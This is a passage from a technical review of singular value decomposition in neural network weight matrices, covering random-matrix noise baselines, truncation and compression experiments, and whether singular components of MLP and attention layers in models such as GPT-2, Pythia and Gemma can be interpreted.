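Thamm, Staats and Rosenow compared trained networks with this baseline in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022). Over most of the spectrum, the spacing between neighbouring singular values matched that of a random matrix. The singular directions also looked random, except for those with the largest singular values. They concluded that most of a weight matrix holds no relevant information, and that the network's learned information may lie only in the largest components.

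If so, the upper edge of the band is an obvious place to truncate. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022), by the same three researchers, used this boundary to clean up networks trained on partly wrong labels. In *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023) removed components below the upper edge during training. They reasoned that these components probably came from the random starting weights, and that the random part of a matrix does not improve accuracy. On simple image tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, their method removed many parameters without reducing accuracy, and in fully connected networks accuracy rose.

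The threshold can exclude nearly all of a layer's components. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compares two ways of estimating it. In a layer with 1,024 components, trained on handwritten digits, the two estimates left 51 and 47 components above the threshold. When the same kind of network learned to classify small photographs, a harder task, they left 226 and 260. In a layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, only 10 or 11 of 4,096 components passed. The choice of estimate hardly affected accuracy, but Nishikawa and colleagues had picked three small networks whose singular values fit the random-matrix model reasonably well. They note that larger networks tend to fit it worse.

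#### Why the bulk may not be noise

A learned component can be too weak to stand out from the random ones. Nishikawa and colleagues treat a trained matrix as the sum of a learned part and a random part. They use a theorem about how the two mix, which implies that in a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, a learned component less than about half the size of the largest random one produces no singular value outside the band. Its effect is spread over components that look random, so a threshold at the band's upper edge discards it.

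Even when a learned component's singular value rises above the upper edge, its measured direction may be far from the true one. By the same theorem, a learned component about 62% of the size of the upper edge produces a singular value only 3% above that edge. The squared cosine between the measured and true directions is then about 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The random part can also be useful. In an appendix to *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow describe an image classifier whose first two layers stayed frozen at their random starting values. It reached 46% accuracy on ten classes of photographs, compared with 53.5% when they trained every layer. They then deleted components that made up 80% of the summed singular values in the first two layers of both networks. The fully trained network still scored 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance.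 Its later layers had learned to work with the outputs of the two random matrices, so the network needed those matrices even though they contained nothing learned.

A third problem affects MLP matrices in particular. A rule that deletes every singular value below the upper edge also deletes any below the lower edge, where a random matrix would have none.

### Outliers at both ends

*Small Singular Values Matter*, published at NeurIPS 2025, is mainly about these small outliers. Staats and colleagues examined BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Some matrices, notably the attention output matrices, stayed close to the random baseline. Others had singular values well above the band, and several MLP matrices also had some below it.

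To test whether the outliers reflected something learned, Staats and colleagues ran text through each model and computed the covariance matrix of the activations entering each weight matrix. Its eigenvectors are the separate directions along which these activations vary. For every component of the weight matrix, they recorded the largest cosine between its input direction and any eigenvector.

In the tenth block of BERT, the up matrix had outliers at both ends of its spectrum, and their cosines with the best-matching eigenvectors of the data were above 0.5. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.12 with the closest of 768 eigenvectors. Components inside the random band had much lower cosines than the outliers. Training had therefore aligned both the smallest and the largest components with directions in the data.

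The pattern varied with the model and the depth. It appeared in both the up and down matrices of Pythia's tenth block, but in the fifteenth block the small components of the down matrix had no overlap. In Llama, the pattern appeared in the gate and up matrices, but the small components of the down matrix had little overlap.

The cosine test shows that a component matches one of the activations' directions, but not how much the activations vary along that direction, so the match might be with a direction that hardly matters. The position of the band is also uncertain, because Staats and colleagues set it using the overall variance of each matrix's entries, which large outliers inflate. If the outliers accounted for 20% of a matrix's squared size, the estimated lower edge would be about 12% too high, and some ordinary components could look unusually small.

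#### When the small outliers appear

Staats and colleagues followed the overlap over time using copies of Pythia that its developers had saved throughout training. After 1,000 training steps, the largest components of every type of matrix had already begun to line up with the activations. In the MLP matrices, the smallest components began to line up only late in training, and their overlap showed an especially large increase in the up matrix.

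Their explanation starts from the shape of the matrices. No component of a rectangular matrix starts near zero, so training can shrink one to weaken its direction relative to the others. In a square matrix, many components start near zero, so a component's small size is less informative. The published version adds a linear random-matrix model to explain how a small component can hold more information than a larger one.

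This can't be the whole explanation for why small components matter. If training had shrunk a component only to suppress a useless direction, deleting the component would suppress that direction completely and should do no harm.

### Removing a tenth of the spectrum at a time

Staats and colleagues tested directly how much deleting components harms Pythia. They sorted the components of each matrix by singular value and divided them into ten equal groups. They then deleted the same group from every matrix of one type in the model, such as every up matrix, and measured the rise in perplexity on text from books.

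Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers, the damage shrank steadily as the deleted values got smaller. In the up and down matrices it fell and then rose again, so deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle. According to the abstract of the published version, removing the singular values that depart from the random baseline raised perplexity far more than removing those within it.

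This result doesn't depend on where the edges of the band lie, because Staats and colleagues divided the components into tenths by rank. It means that deleting 10% of the components from Pythia's MLP matrices would do less damage if they came from the middle of the ranking than if they were those with the smallest singular values. The result is less informative about heavy compression, which deletes several tenths at once.

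Staats and colleagues didn't test why these small components matter. The components' inputs may be strong, which whitening would correct for, or later layers may be sensitive to their outputs, which whitening would not correct for. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the damage a whitened ranking would avoid.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues then tested BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. They deleted a tenth of the components from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning the model on the questions.

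Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values ruined performance, whether it was done before or after fine-tuning. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning kept accuracy within the normal variation between five training runs, but deleting it after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. The published abstract reports that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups.

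The comparison in the February 2025 preprint doesn't establish its conclusion that small components become important only through fine-tuning, because only a model that loses them before fine-tuning can adapt to their removal as it trains. Deleting them after fine-tuning and then training the model again would show how much of the difference comes from this adaptation. The Pythia experiment is also evidence against the conclusion, because the smallest tenth of the MLP components mattered without any fine-tuning.

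Staats and colleagues use the same idea to explain why LASER could improve a model by removing small components. LASER's models were not fine-tuned further before the edit. But LASER truncated a single matrix, while the BERT test deleted components from nearly all matrices, and that difference alone could explain the opposite results.

The length of fine-tuning may matter too. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a small individual project, repeated the deletions on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The smallest components were critical early in fine-tuning and became less so as it went on. This is weak evidence against the idea that fine-tuning stores more and more of its results in the small components.

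#### Small components of the weights and of the update

Truncation can also be applied to the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, rather than to the weights themselves. *Shortcuts in the Tail* subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeps only the components of the difference with the largest singular values. It tests this on three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four classification tasks. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the models relied less on shortcuts, meaning cues that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the gap due to the shortcut shrank by a factor of up to five.

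The trailing components that did more harm than good in this case belong to the fine-tuning update, whereas Staats and colleagues deleted trailing components of the weights themselves. Suppose the original matrix is diag(10, 1) and fine-tuning adds diag(0, 0.5). The leading component of the update changes the second entry, which is the trailing component of the original matrix. Fine-tuning could therefore make its most useful changes in the small components of a matrix, and the update's own trailing components could still be disposable.

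#### The extension to alignment

The preprint extends the BERT result to alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. If this training also works through small components, truncating an aligned model could undo it.

That is an inference. Staats and colleagues truncated models that had been fine-tuned to answer reading questions, and they didn't test refusals or any other aligned behaviour. Learning to answer questions about a passage may change the weights quite differently from learning to refuse harmful requests. The abstract of the published version doesn't mention alignment.

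### Weighting the error by its effect on the loss

Hsu and colleagues had found the same problem in 2022, when they applied plain SVD to a 12-layer BERT model fine-tuned to judge how similar two sentences are. Deleting the tenth of the components with the smallest singular values reduced performance as much as deleting the second-largest tenth. Because the singular values predicted the damage poorly, Hsu and colleagues looked for a ranking that took account of the task.

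Fisher-weighted SVD measures each weight's importance by its Fisher information. It computes this by squaring the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight on each training example, then averaging the squares.

Ideally, the method would multiply the squared error in every weight by that weight's importance. No direct formula solves this version of the problem, so Hsu and colleagues gave all the weights in a row the same importance, the sum of their individual values. With Iᵢ as the importance of row i, the method finds the rank-k matrix W′ that minimises:

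I₁‖row 1 of W − row 1 of W′‖² + I₂‖row 2 of W − row 2 of W′‖² + …

The method solves this exactly by multiplying each row by the square root of its importance, truncating the SVD of the result, and then dividing each row by the same square root.

For example, if W = diag(4, 1) has row importances of 1 and 25, plain SVD truncated to rank 1 keeps the component of size 4. Fisher-weighted SVD first scales each row by the square root of its importance, which gives diag(4, 5), so it keeps the second component instead. Its weighted squared error is 16, compared with 25 for plain SVD.

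Giving every weight in a row the same importance is a crude approximation, because a row with one vital weight and thousands of unimportant ones can get the same value as a row of moderately important weights. The method also needs a model that has already learned the task, and further training of the compressed model can make the importance estimates outdated. The method still deletes the components with the smallest singular values, but the scaling changes which components those are.

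### The smallest directions of the unembedding

The clearest explanation of how a small component can matter concerns a matrix outside the MLP layers, the unembedding. It converts a language model's final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. No later layer can compensate for an error in the unembedding.

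Weilun Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the unembedding matrix in seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Xu sorted the directions of the hidden state by singular value and took the smallest 5%. For each of 1,024 texts, Xu replaced the state's component along those directions with its average over other texts, then compared the effect with that of changes of the same magnitude in random directions.

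Changes along the directions with the smallest singular values moved the logits less than random changes did, as expected. But in every model they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. In Qwen3-8B, their effect, measured by KL divergence, was 3.5 times that of random changes. Across the ten models, they changed the most probable token in 25% to 48% of texts, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes.

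#### Why small changes in the scores can matter

A singular value measures how far a direction moves the logits of all tokens, counting each token equally, but the prediction depends almost entirely on a few plausible tokens. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, raising one logit by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes their probabilities to 73% and 27%. Making the same changes to the logits of two tokens that each have a probability of one in a million hardly affects the prediction.

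In Xu's models, the plausible tokens differed from one another disproportionately along the directions with the smallest singular values. Xu took the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two most probable tokens in each text and measured how much of its squared length lay in the smallest 5% of directions. The share was several times the 5% expected by chance, but it was below 5% for two tokens picked at random from the vocabulary.

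Much of this comes from word frequency. Pairs of common tokens picked without regard to the text had 7 to 11 times the share of random pairs, and the two leading candidates had 1.3 to 1.6 times the share of the common pairs. When Xu flattened the predictions so that many more tokens became plausible, the smallest directions no longer had an outsized effect.

The damage was also uneven across texts. In the typical text, removing the smallest directions raised the loss about as much as removing random ones, and most of the extra loss came from a tenth of the texts. This may help explain why, as Xu notes, earlier work found task accuracy largely unchanged after removing the smallest 5% to 15% of the unembedding's singular values.

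#### Truncating by size, at random and by consequence

Xu then truncated the unembedding itself, without retraining, and compared several ways of choosing what to delete. One of them ranks each direction by the expected change in the prediction if it goes:

expected change = average over texts of ½ · d² · σ² · V

Here d is how far the text's hidden state lies from the average along that direction, and σ is the singular value. V is the probability-weighted variance, across tokens, of the pattern in which the direction moves the logits. The singular value is only one of the three factors, so a direction with a smaller singular value can have a larger expected change. For example, a direction with σ = 2, d² = 1 and V = 0.01 has an expected change of 0.02, while one with σ = 1, d² = 4 and V = 0.05 has an expected change of 0.1.

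Removing 20% of the rank gave these differences in loss, measured in nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural):

| Comparison | Difference in loss across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Smallest singular values, against random directions | 0.11 to 1.24 higher |
| Ranked by consequence, against random directions | 0.07 to 0.28 lower |
| Ranked by consequence, against smallest singular values | 0.28 to 1.42 lower |

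An extra 1.24 nats multiplies perplexity by about 3.5. Deleting directions at random would therefore have been better than deleting those with the smallest singular values in all ten models. The directions ranked for deletion by consequence overlapped with those with the smallest singular values by no more than 27%.

Whitened truncation did even better in nine of the ten models at this level, although it doesn't use V. Accounting for the inputs was enough for it to keep part of what plain truncation deleted. The damage came from ranking by singular value alone, and correcting this didn't require gradients or Fisher information.

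The directions with the largest singular values remained important. Removing the top 5% raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom 5% in nine of the ten models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the top 5% raised the loss by 0.60 nats and removing the bottom 5% raised it by 0.79.

#### Does the lesson carry over to MLP layers?

The mechanism Xu identifies may not apply to MLP matrices, because it depends on the softmax that follows the unembedding. An up matrix is followed by a nonlinearity, the down matrix and usually many more blocks, any of which may reduce or amplify an error. No short list of plausible tokens determines which of the up matrix's outputs matter. Xu leaves open whether earlier layers show the same mismatch between the size of a singular value and the importance of its component.

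The general point applies to MLP layers, because their singular values also weight every output direction equally, while the rest of the model does not. The experiments on Pythia show a similar pattern, in which damage is greatest at the top of the spectrum and rises again at the bottom. The similarity may be a coincidence, since nobody has shown that the small components of MLP matrices separate plausible tokens.

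The connection is most direct for the down matrices in the last few blocks, which write to the residual stream shortly before the unembedding. Xu found that late in the model, the residual stream varied 1.5 to 6.6 times as much along the unembedding directions with the smallest singular values as the number of those directions would suggest. The model evidently writes along these directions, and MLP layers may contribute. One could test this by deleting the trailing components of a late down matrix and measuring how much of the resulting change falls along those directions.

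This problem is most likely to affect methods that rank the components of the raw weights, including plain SVD compression, LASER and most attempts to interpret singular directions.

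## Can people read meaning in the singular components of an MLP?

Many of the leading components in GPT-2's MLP matrices point towards groups of related words, such as words about politics. It is much less certain that those words describe what the components do. Most experiments that change a component and measure the effect have been done on attention heads, and no one seems to have shown that readable components account for most of what an MLP layer does.

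Claims that components are meaningful rest on three kinds of evidence. The weakest is that a component's direction matches a list of words that look related. Causal evidence is stronger, and comes from changing the component and checking that the model's predictions change as the words suggest. The third kind is coverage, which means that the readable components together produce most of the layer's output. Each kind needs its own experiment, because a component can match a list of related words and still make no difference to a task.

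### Turning components into word lists

Millidge and Black (2022), at the AI company Conjecture, looked for meaning in the singular components of GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They mainly used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks. They chose singular components over individual hidden units because most of the units looked to them like mixtures of unrelated ideas.

Each component of an MLP matrix has one direction in the residual stream, and the unembedding has a vector of the same length for every token. The dot product of the two gives each token a score:

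score of token t = wₜ · d

Here d is the component's direction and wₜ is the token's vector. Millidge and Black listed the highest-scoring tokens for each component and looked for a theme. The list suggests what a component of an input matrix responds to, or what a component of an output matrix adds to the residual stream.

In one MLP input matrix, one component's list was mostly about politics and another's was about online businesses. Attention heads gave similar results. In one head, successive components covered writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Matrices of random numbers gave no themes.

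Each component also has a second list, made up of the lowest-scoring tokens. Reversing both of the component's directions swaps the two lists but leaves the component unchanged, so the lowest-scoring tokens are as valid for interpreting it as the highest-scoring ones. One component of an attention head had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other.

#### How many components were readable

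Millidge and Black spent about six hours judging 960 components by hand, the first 40 from every MLP input matrix. They counted a component as readable if roughly 70% to 80% of its top tokens fitted a theme, and rejected any whose top tokens clearly mixed several themes. They considered about 70% to 80% of the leading components in the later blocks highly interpretable, but most of those in the first five or so blocks were unreadable.

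The largest component was usually unreadable too, because its list consisted of very common or very rare tokens. The components that followed it were the most readable, and readability then declined. Brown, commenting on the work, described a similar pattern in image networks, where the top component was systematically harder to interpret. In one network it tended to encode a fur or hair texture shared by many classes of image. A component may be large because it reflects something common to most inputs, which would also make it uninformative about any one of them.

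Millidge and Black then had GPT-3 label the first 30 components of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check each label. The share of components whose label passed the check rose from about 40–50% in the early blocks to 80–90% in the later ones. By this test, the largest component seemed as readable as the rest, which Millidge and Black call a major inconsistency with their own judgements.

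The prompt may have caused some of the disagreement. One of its worked examples labelled a list of common words and punctuation marks "prepositions", although only five of the 15 items were prepositions. The human judges had rejected similar lists from the largest component. Millidge and Black also warn that GPT-3 tended to find themes that weren't there.

Both counts cover only a small part of each matrix. The first 40 components are about 4% of the 1,024 in each of GPT-2 medium's MLP matrices. By about the hundredth component, Millidge and Black found most lists unreadable. They suggest that either the MLP layers store little meaning beyond that point or word lists fail to capture it. The second explanation better fits the Pythia experiments by Staats and colleagues, in which deleting the smallest MLP components did more damage than deleting those in the middle.

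#### MLP layers and attention heads

The components of a single attention head often covered different aspects of one broad subject, such as law, while an MLP matrix contained many unrelated subjects, though its individual components still separated them well. Millidge and Black suggest that each MLP layer has to handle more subjects because a model has far fewer MLP layers than heads.

MLP components also stayed readable further down the ranking than attention head components. A head in GPT-2 medium has only 64 nonzero components, and these often became unclear after about 30, while MLP components were often still readable after 50. The input matrices of GPT-2 medium gave clearer lists than the output matrices, but Millidge and Black found no such difference across the three model sizes.

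#### What the lists leave out

A readable list doesn't prove that the model uses the theme. One commenter noted that researchers had long found readable themes by applying the SVD to a table of word counts for each document. Words about the same subject tend to appear together, so any matrix that reflects this pattern can produce themed lists. The commenter was unsure whether this weakens the finding, since much of what a language model learns may consist of such associations.

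The words also describe only part of each direction. When Millidge and Black converted a component's top words back into a direction, the result had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the original, so it captured about a quarter of the original's squared length. They didn't know why the match was so poor.

### Components with similar singular values

Another commenter objected that some singular directions aren't well defined. Suppose two components have the same singular value σ, so that together they contribute σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ). Any angle θ gives another pair of output directions:

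u₁′ = cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · u₂

u₂′ = −sin θ · u₁ + cos θ · u₂

Rotating v₁ and v₂ by the same angle gives v₁′ and v₂′. Multiplying everything out makes the mixed terms cancel:

u₁′v₁′ᵀ + u₂′v₂′ᵀ = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ

The rotated pair is as valid an SVD as the original. If the original components were about politics and business, a 45° rotation would give two components that each mix both subjects.

Exact ties between singular values are rare in trained matrices, but near-ties cause almost the same problem because a tiny change in the weights can rotate the singular directions by a large angle. For example, the singular directions of diag(1.01, 1) lie along the two axes, and adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries rotates them by about 32°. The same change to diag(2, 1) rotates them by about 0.6°.

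Millidge, replying for the authors, agreed with the mathematics but doubted that it explained their results. The original plot had made an attention head's singular values look closer together than they were. A corrected plot showed the values falling roughly exponentially, with none very close to its neighbours.

This is less reassuring for MLP matrices, which have many more components. If singular values fall steadily by a factor of 10 from first to last, neighbouring values differ by about 3.7% in a head with 64 components, but by only 0.2% in an MLP matrix with 1,024.

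The leading MLP components are probably less prone to mixing than this average suggests. Millidge described the MLP singular values as following a power law, which makes the gaps between them widest at the top. If the values were inversely proportional to the square root of rank, the first would be 41% larger than the second, while the 40th would be only 1.2% larger than the 41st. Lists could therefore become harder to read further down the ranking because the SVD mixes neighbouring components, even if the model stores meaningful information there.

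One could test whether the individual singular directions are especially meaningful by randomly rotating groups of components with similar singular values, then asking judges to label the original and rotated directions without knowing which are which. If the rotated directions were just as readable, the SVD would have found a meaningful subspace, but its individual directions would be no more meaningful than others in that subspace.

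### Directions that the model may not use

Millidge and Black ranked components by the raw weights, so a highly ranked component may have little effect if the inputs rarely vary along its direction. The model might also use a direction that combines several singular components. Millidge acknowledged in the comments that the method can't rule this out.

The same problem arises in research on attention heads. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) note that several studies had assumed, without sound justification, that singular vectors reveal a model's features. They investigate when and why this assumption holds. The paper's title indicates that it does hold for attention heads, but the result may not carry over to MLP layers, which have a nonlinear step that acts on each hidden unit separately.

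### What happens when a component changes

Millidge and Black tested an attention component associated with fire by deleting it and giving the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". This reduced the probability of "fire" much more than deleting other components did. Deleting a component associated with ice increased the probability of "fire".

This is causal evidence that the word lists meant something in that head. Millidge and Black didn't report a similar test of an MLP component. They found that deleting one component rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many layers do similar work.

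#### Detector–effector units

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, use SVD to interpret MLP layers throughout the GPT-2 family. They call each singular component a detector–effector unit. One of its directions detects a pattern in the input, and the unit writes the other direction, scaled by the strength of the match.

In an MLP layer's output matrix, each unit matches its detector v against h, the vector of hidden units after the nonlinear step, and writes along its effector u. If one ignores the normalisation before the unembedding, component i directly changes the score of token t by:

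σᵢ(vᵢ · h)(uᵢ · wₜ)

For example, if σ is 5, the match v · h is 0.4 and u · wₜ is 0.3, the component raises the token's score by 0.6. If the match is −0.4, the component lowers the score by 0.6. This calculation depends on the text the model is processing, unlike a word list, so it can show when a component has little or no effect.

Input matrices are harder to analyse because their effectors are directions in the space of hidden units. The nonlinear step changes the output of these matrices, so their components' effects on a token's score don't simply add up.

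Xue and Andrzejak's method, Native Network Anatomy, measures each component's direct causal contribution to the model's predictions. They present it as an alternative to trained interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a few active features. Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computation, and the result only approximates the original activations, whereas an SVD needs no training and reproduces the weights exactly. Xue and Andrzejak report that their method finds the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than trained methods.

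Speed and exactness don't make the components meaningful, however, because even a matrix of random numbers has an exact SVD. A component's direct contribution to a prediction also leaves out its effects on later layers, which may cancel or amplify that contribution. Measuring the direct contribution still gives better causal evidence than a word list, because it links each component to a particular prediction.

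#### Do the words predict the effect?

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested how well a word list predicts what happens when the model writes along a direction. They split each matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, into blocks of columns called tiles and applied the SVD to each tile. They then added one of the resulting directions to a layer's output and measured how every token's score changed.

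The table compares those changes with the scores from projecting the direction straight onto the vocabulary. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the projection put all the tokens in the right order.

| Layers (numbered from 0) | Rank correlation, MLP down matrices |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 |
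| 25 | 0.91 |

In the early layers, the projection predicted almost nothing about the actual effect. This may be another reason why Millidge and Black couldn't read most components there. The components may do something specific, but later layers transform it before it reaches the vocabulary. The correlation is high in the last layer, as expected, because only a normalisation and the unembedding come after it.

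The directions came from blocks of columns, so this tests word lists as a method rather than the components of whole matrices. Still, the correlations in the middle layers are low enough that a word list from those layers is doubtful unless someone has also measured the component's effect.

### Learning which components a task needs

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for the components that GPT-2 Small needs for particular tasks. They decomposed the matrices of every attention head and MLP layer and gave each component a trainable mask value between 0 and 1, much like the switches that Sundrani and colleagues used for compression. Training minimised:

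KL divergence from the original predictions + λ × sum of the mask values

The first term keeps the predictions close to the original, and the second pushes mask values towards zero, with a strength set by λ.

For most matrices, a mask value of zero doesn't delete the component. It changes the component's input to one recorded from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. If m is the mask value, the component receives:

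m × original input + (1 − m) × input from the altered prompt

A component with a mask value of zero still supplies anything the two prompts have in common, such as general grammar, but it can't carry information that distinguishes them. The exception is the query–key matrices, where Ahmad and colleagues remove the masked part.

The model is given three tasks. In the first, it chooses the right name in sentences about Mary and John, like those that Chen, Bruna and Bietti gave to Pythia. In the second, the model completes a year so that it comes after an earlier one. In the third, it chooses "he" or "she" to match a name.

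| Task | Components kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, masked | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 8.7% | 0.21 | 79% | 70% | 77% |
| Completing a year | 4.8% | 0.23 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 33% |
| Choosing a pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 77% | 75% | 86% |

Exact match presumably measures how often the masked model gives the same top answer as the original. It is only 33% on years, although many different years can be correct. The result is clearest for pronouns, where accuracy barely fell.

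These percentages mean that a small share of GPT-2's components carried most of the information that distinguished one prompt from another on a narrow task. Most of the masked components were still running, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 would work with more than 90% of its components removed.

#### Are the components that matter the largest ones?

The trained masks kept the predictions much closer to the original than choosing the components with the largest singular values, and also did better than choosing components at random. The size of the singular values was therefore a poor guide to which components mattered for these tasks. This comparison pools attention and MLP components, and only about half are from MLPs, so it doesn't establish that the important MLP components had small singular values.

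The clearest example comes from an attention head in the last layer. The head's largest component, with a singular value of 22.07, hardly helped to choose between "he" and "she", even though a person reading its top words, which include "herself", "her" and "she", would probably call it the component for female pronouns. Its average activation was 0.755 when the right answer was "he" and 0.774 when it was "she", and its mask value fell almost to zero.

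A component in another head had similar words and a singular value of only 9.15. Its average activation was −0.273 for "he" and 0.652 for "she", and it kept a mask value of 1. It also had the largest singular value in its head, so leading components sometimes matter, but the singular value and the word list weren't enough to identify the ones that do.

The mask shows only that the masked component did little to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The component was strongly active in both, so deleting it could still change how often the model uses female pronouns overall.

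#### Reversing the model's choice of pronoun

Ahmad and colleagues then changed the activations of the pronoun components directly. For each one, they replaced its activation with its average from prompts that called for the opposite pronoun. They also tried multiplying the size of the change. The table gives the share of the model's original "he" or "she" answers that switched to the other pronoun:

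| Size of the change | "He" switched to "she" | "She" switched to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| Doubled | 100% | 67.0% |
| Five times | 100% | 100% |

This is good causal evidence that the components can control the choice of pronoun, although at normal strength the intervention worked well in only one direction. The five-fold changes go well beyond the components' ordinary activations, so they are better evidence that the components can control the choice than of how the model usually makes it. All the components belonged to attention heads, so the experiment doesn't test whether MLP components can be controlled in the same way.

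Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their masks can keep or suppress only the singular directions, not combinations of them. The method can therefore find the most useful components within the SVD, but it can't show that the SVD divides the matrix in the right way. If masks trained on randomly rotated directions needed many more directions to give the same predictions, that would be evidence that the singular directions are special.

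### How much of the layer do the components cover?

A commenter asked Millidge and Black what would happen if they deleted every unreadable component, or every readable one. They hadn't tried either, and Millidge expected both edits to do too much damage. Earlier compression results support this for the unreadable components. Deleting them would leave only the first 100 of 1,024 components in every MLP matrix, a much harsher truncation than those that reduced larger models to chance accuracy.

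Manvi and Tajreen measured coverage more directly, using the output of Gemma-2-2B's layers on Wikipedia text. For each direction, they calculated the average share of the output's squared length that lay along it, then subtracted the share along a random direction. These are the averages for the MLP down matrices:

| Layer | Directions from blocks of columns | Directions from the whole matrix | Individual columns |
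|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.000 |

Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single SVD of the whole matrix summarises its output badly, and that splitting the matrix into blocks finds much better directions. But they compare the average share of the output per direction, which favours directions that duplicate one another. Their default settings give 18 blocks with two directions each, or 36 in total. The whole matrix's directions are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 1, and the average for 36 of them can't exceed 0.028.

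The directions from separate blocks don't have this limit. In layer 12, their shares would add up to 36 × 0.122 = 4.4, which is possible only if many of the directions are similar. So the comparison doesn't show that the blocks cover more of the output.

The same calculation makes the whole-matrix SVD look better, at least in terms of size, than Manvi and Tajreen suggest. If they used the leading 36 of its 2,304 directions (1.6%), an average of about 0.015 per direction means that those 36 together carried roughly half of the output's squared length.

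A high score can mislead, because the measure doesn't subtract the layer's average output. If a layer added nearly the same large vector at every position, that vector's direction would score highly even though it wouldn't help distinguish one text from another. Manvi and Tajreen also warn that a direction can account for much of the output without meaning anything to a person, and they didn't label the directions with words.

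Millidge and Black judged the meaning of components in GPT-2, and Manvi and Tajreen measured how much of the output components produced in Gemma, but neither study did both. Ahmad and colleagues' masks cover only the differences between prompts in three small tasks.

### Gated layers and newer models

Most of this research uses GPT-2, whose MLP layers have no gate, unlike those of most newer models. A gate can almost switch off a hidden unit, but that unit's weights still count in full in an SVD of the up matrix.

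Gemma's up matrices failed Manvi and Tajreen's tests with the original weights but passed after a correction for the gate. The correction usually multiplied each row by its hidden unit's average gate value. For example, if two rows have the same weights but average gate values of 2 and 0.1, the corrected rows differ in size by a factor of 20. The correction is approximate because the gate changes with every token.

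In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) studies newer models such as Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. For each input text, he finds a linear system that gives nearly the same output as the model, then converts that system's singular vectors into tokens. This method accounts for the gates, because their values are fixed once the text is fixed. But the components describe the model's response to only one text, so they can't serve as a general list of what an MLP matrix contains.

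## Do other decompositions find better components than the SVD?

In toy models whose true components are known, other decompositions recover components that the SVD can't find. In language models, people can often interpret the learned components, but researchers have mostly compared these methods with one another rather than with the SVD. A better decomposition also doesn't show which parts matter, since even the size of a connection between two meaningful features is a poor guide to its effect.

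### More features than dimensions

The SVD of a matrix has at most as many components as the matrix's smaller dimension, and their directions are orthogonal. A model's features don't have to meet either constraint. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works if few features are active at once, because the overlaps then seldom cause errors.

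Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions as the vectors A = (3, 1), B = (−1, −3) and C = (−2, 3). The matrix W that writes them has A, B and C as its columns, so its rows are (3, −1, −2) and (1, −3, 3). To read the features back, the network multiplies by Wᵀ and applies ReLU. If only A is present, the three readings before ReLU are 10, −6 and −3, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. B and C can also be recovered when present alone. If all three are present, the readings are 1, −3 and 3, so ReLU sets B's reading to zero even though B is present.

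The two rows happen to be at right angles, so each row gives one singular component. The leading component has size √19 (about 4.4) and writes along (0, 1). The other has size √14 (about 3.7) and writes along (1, 0). No feature lies along either direction, and both components respond to all three features. Truncated to the leading component, the matrix would write A and C in the same direction and B in the opposite one.

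Three rank-one pieces describe this matrix better. Each piece keeps one column of W and sets the others to zero. The pieces add up to W, and an input with one feature needs only one of them, but both singular components. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that the SVD can't find such pieces, because the number of pieces exceeds the rank of W.

A matrix has infinitely many decompositions if the components don't have to be perpendicular, so a method needs another criterion for choosing one. Merullo and colleagues' curvature ranking avoids this problem by keeping the directions perpendicular.

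### Splitting weights by what each input needs

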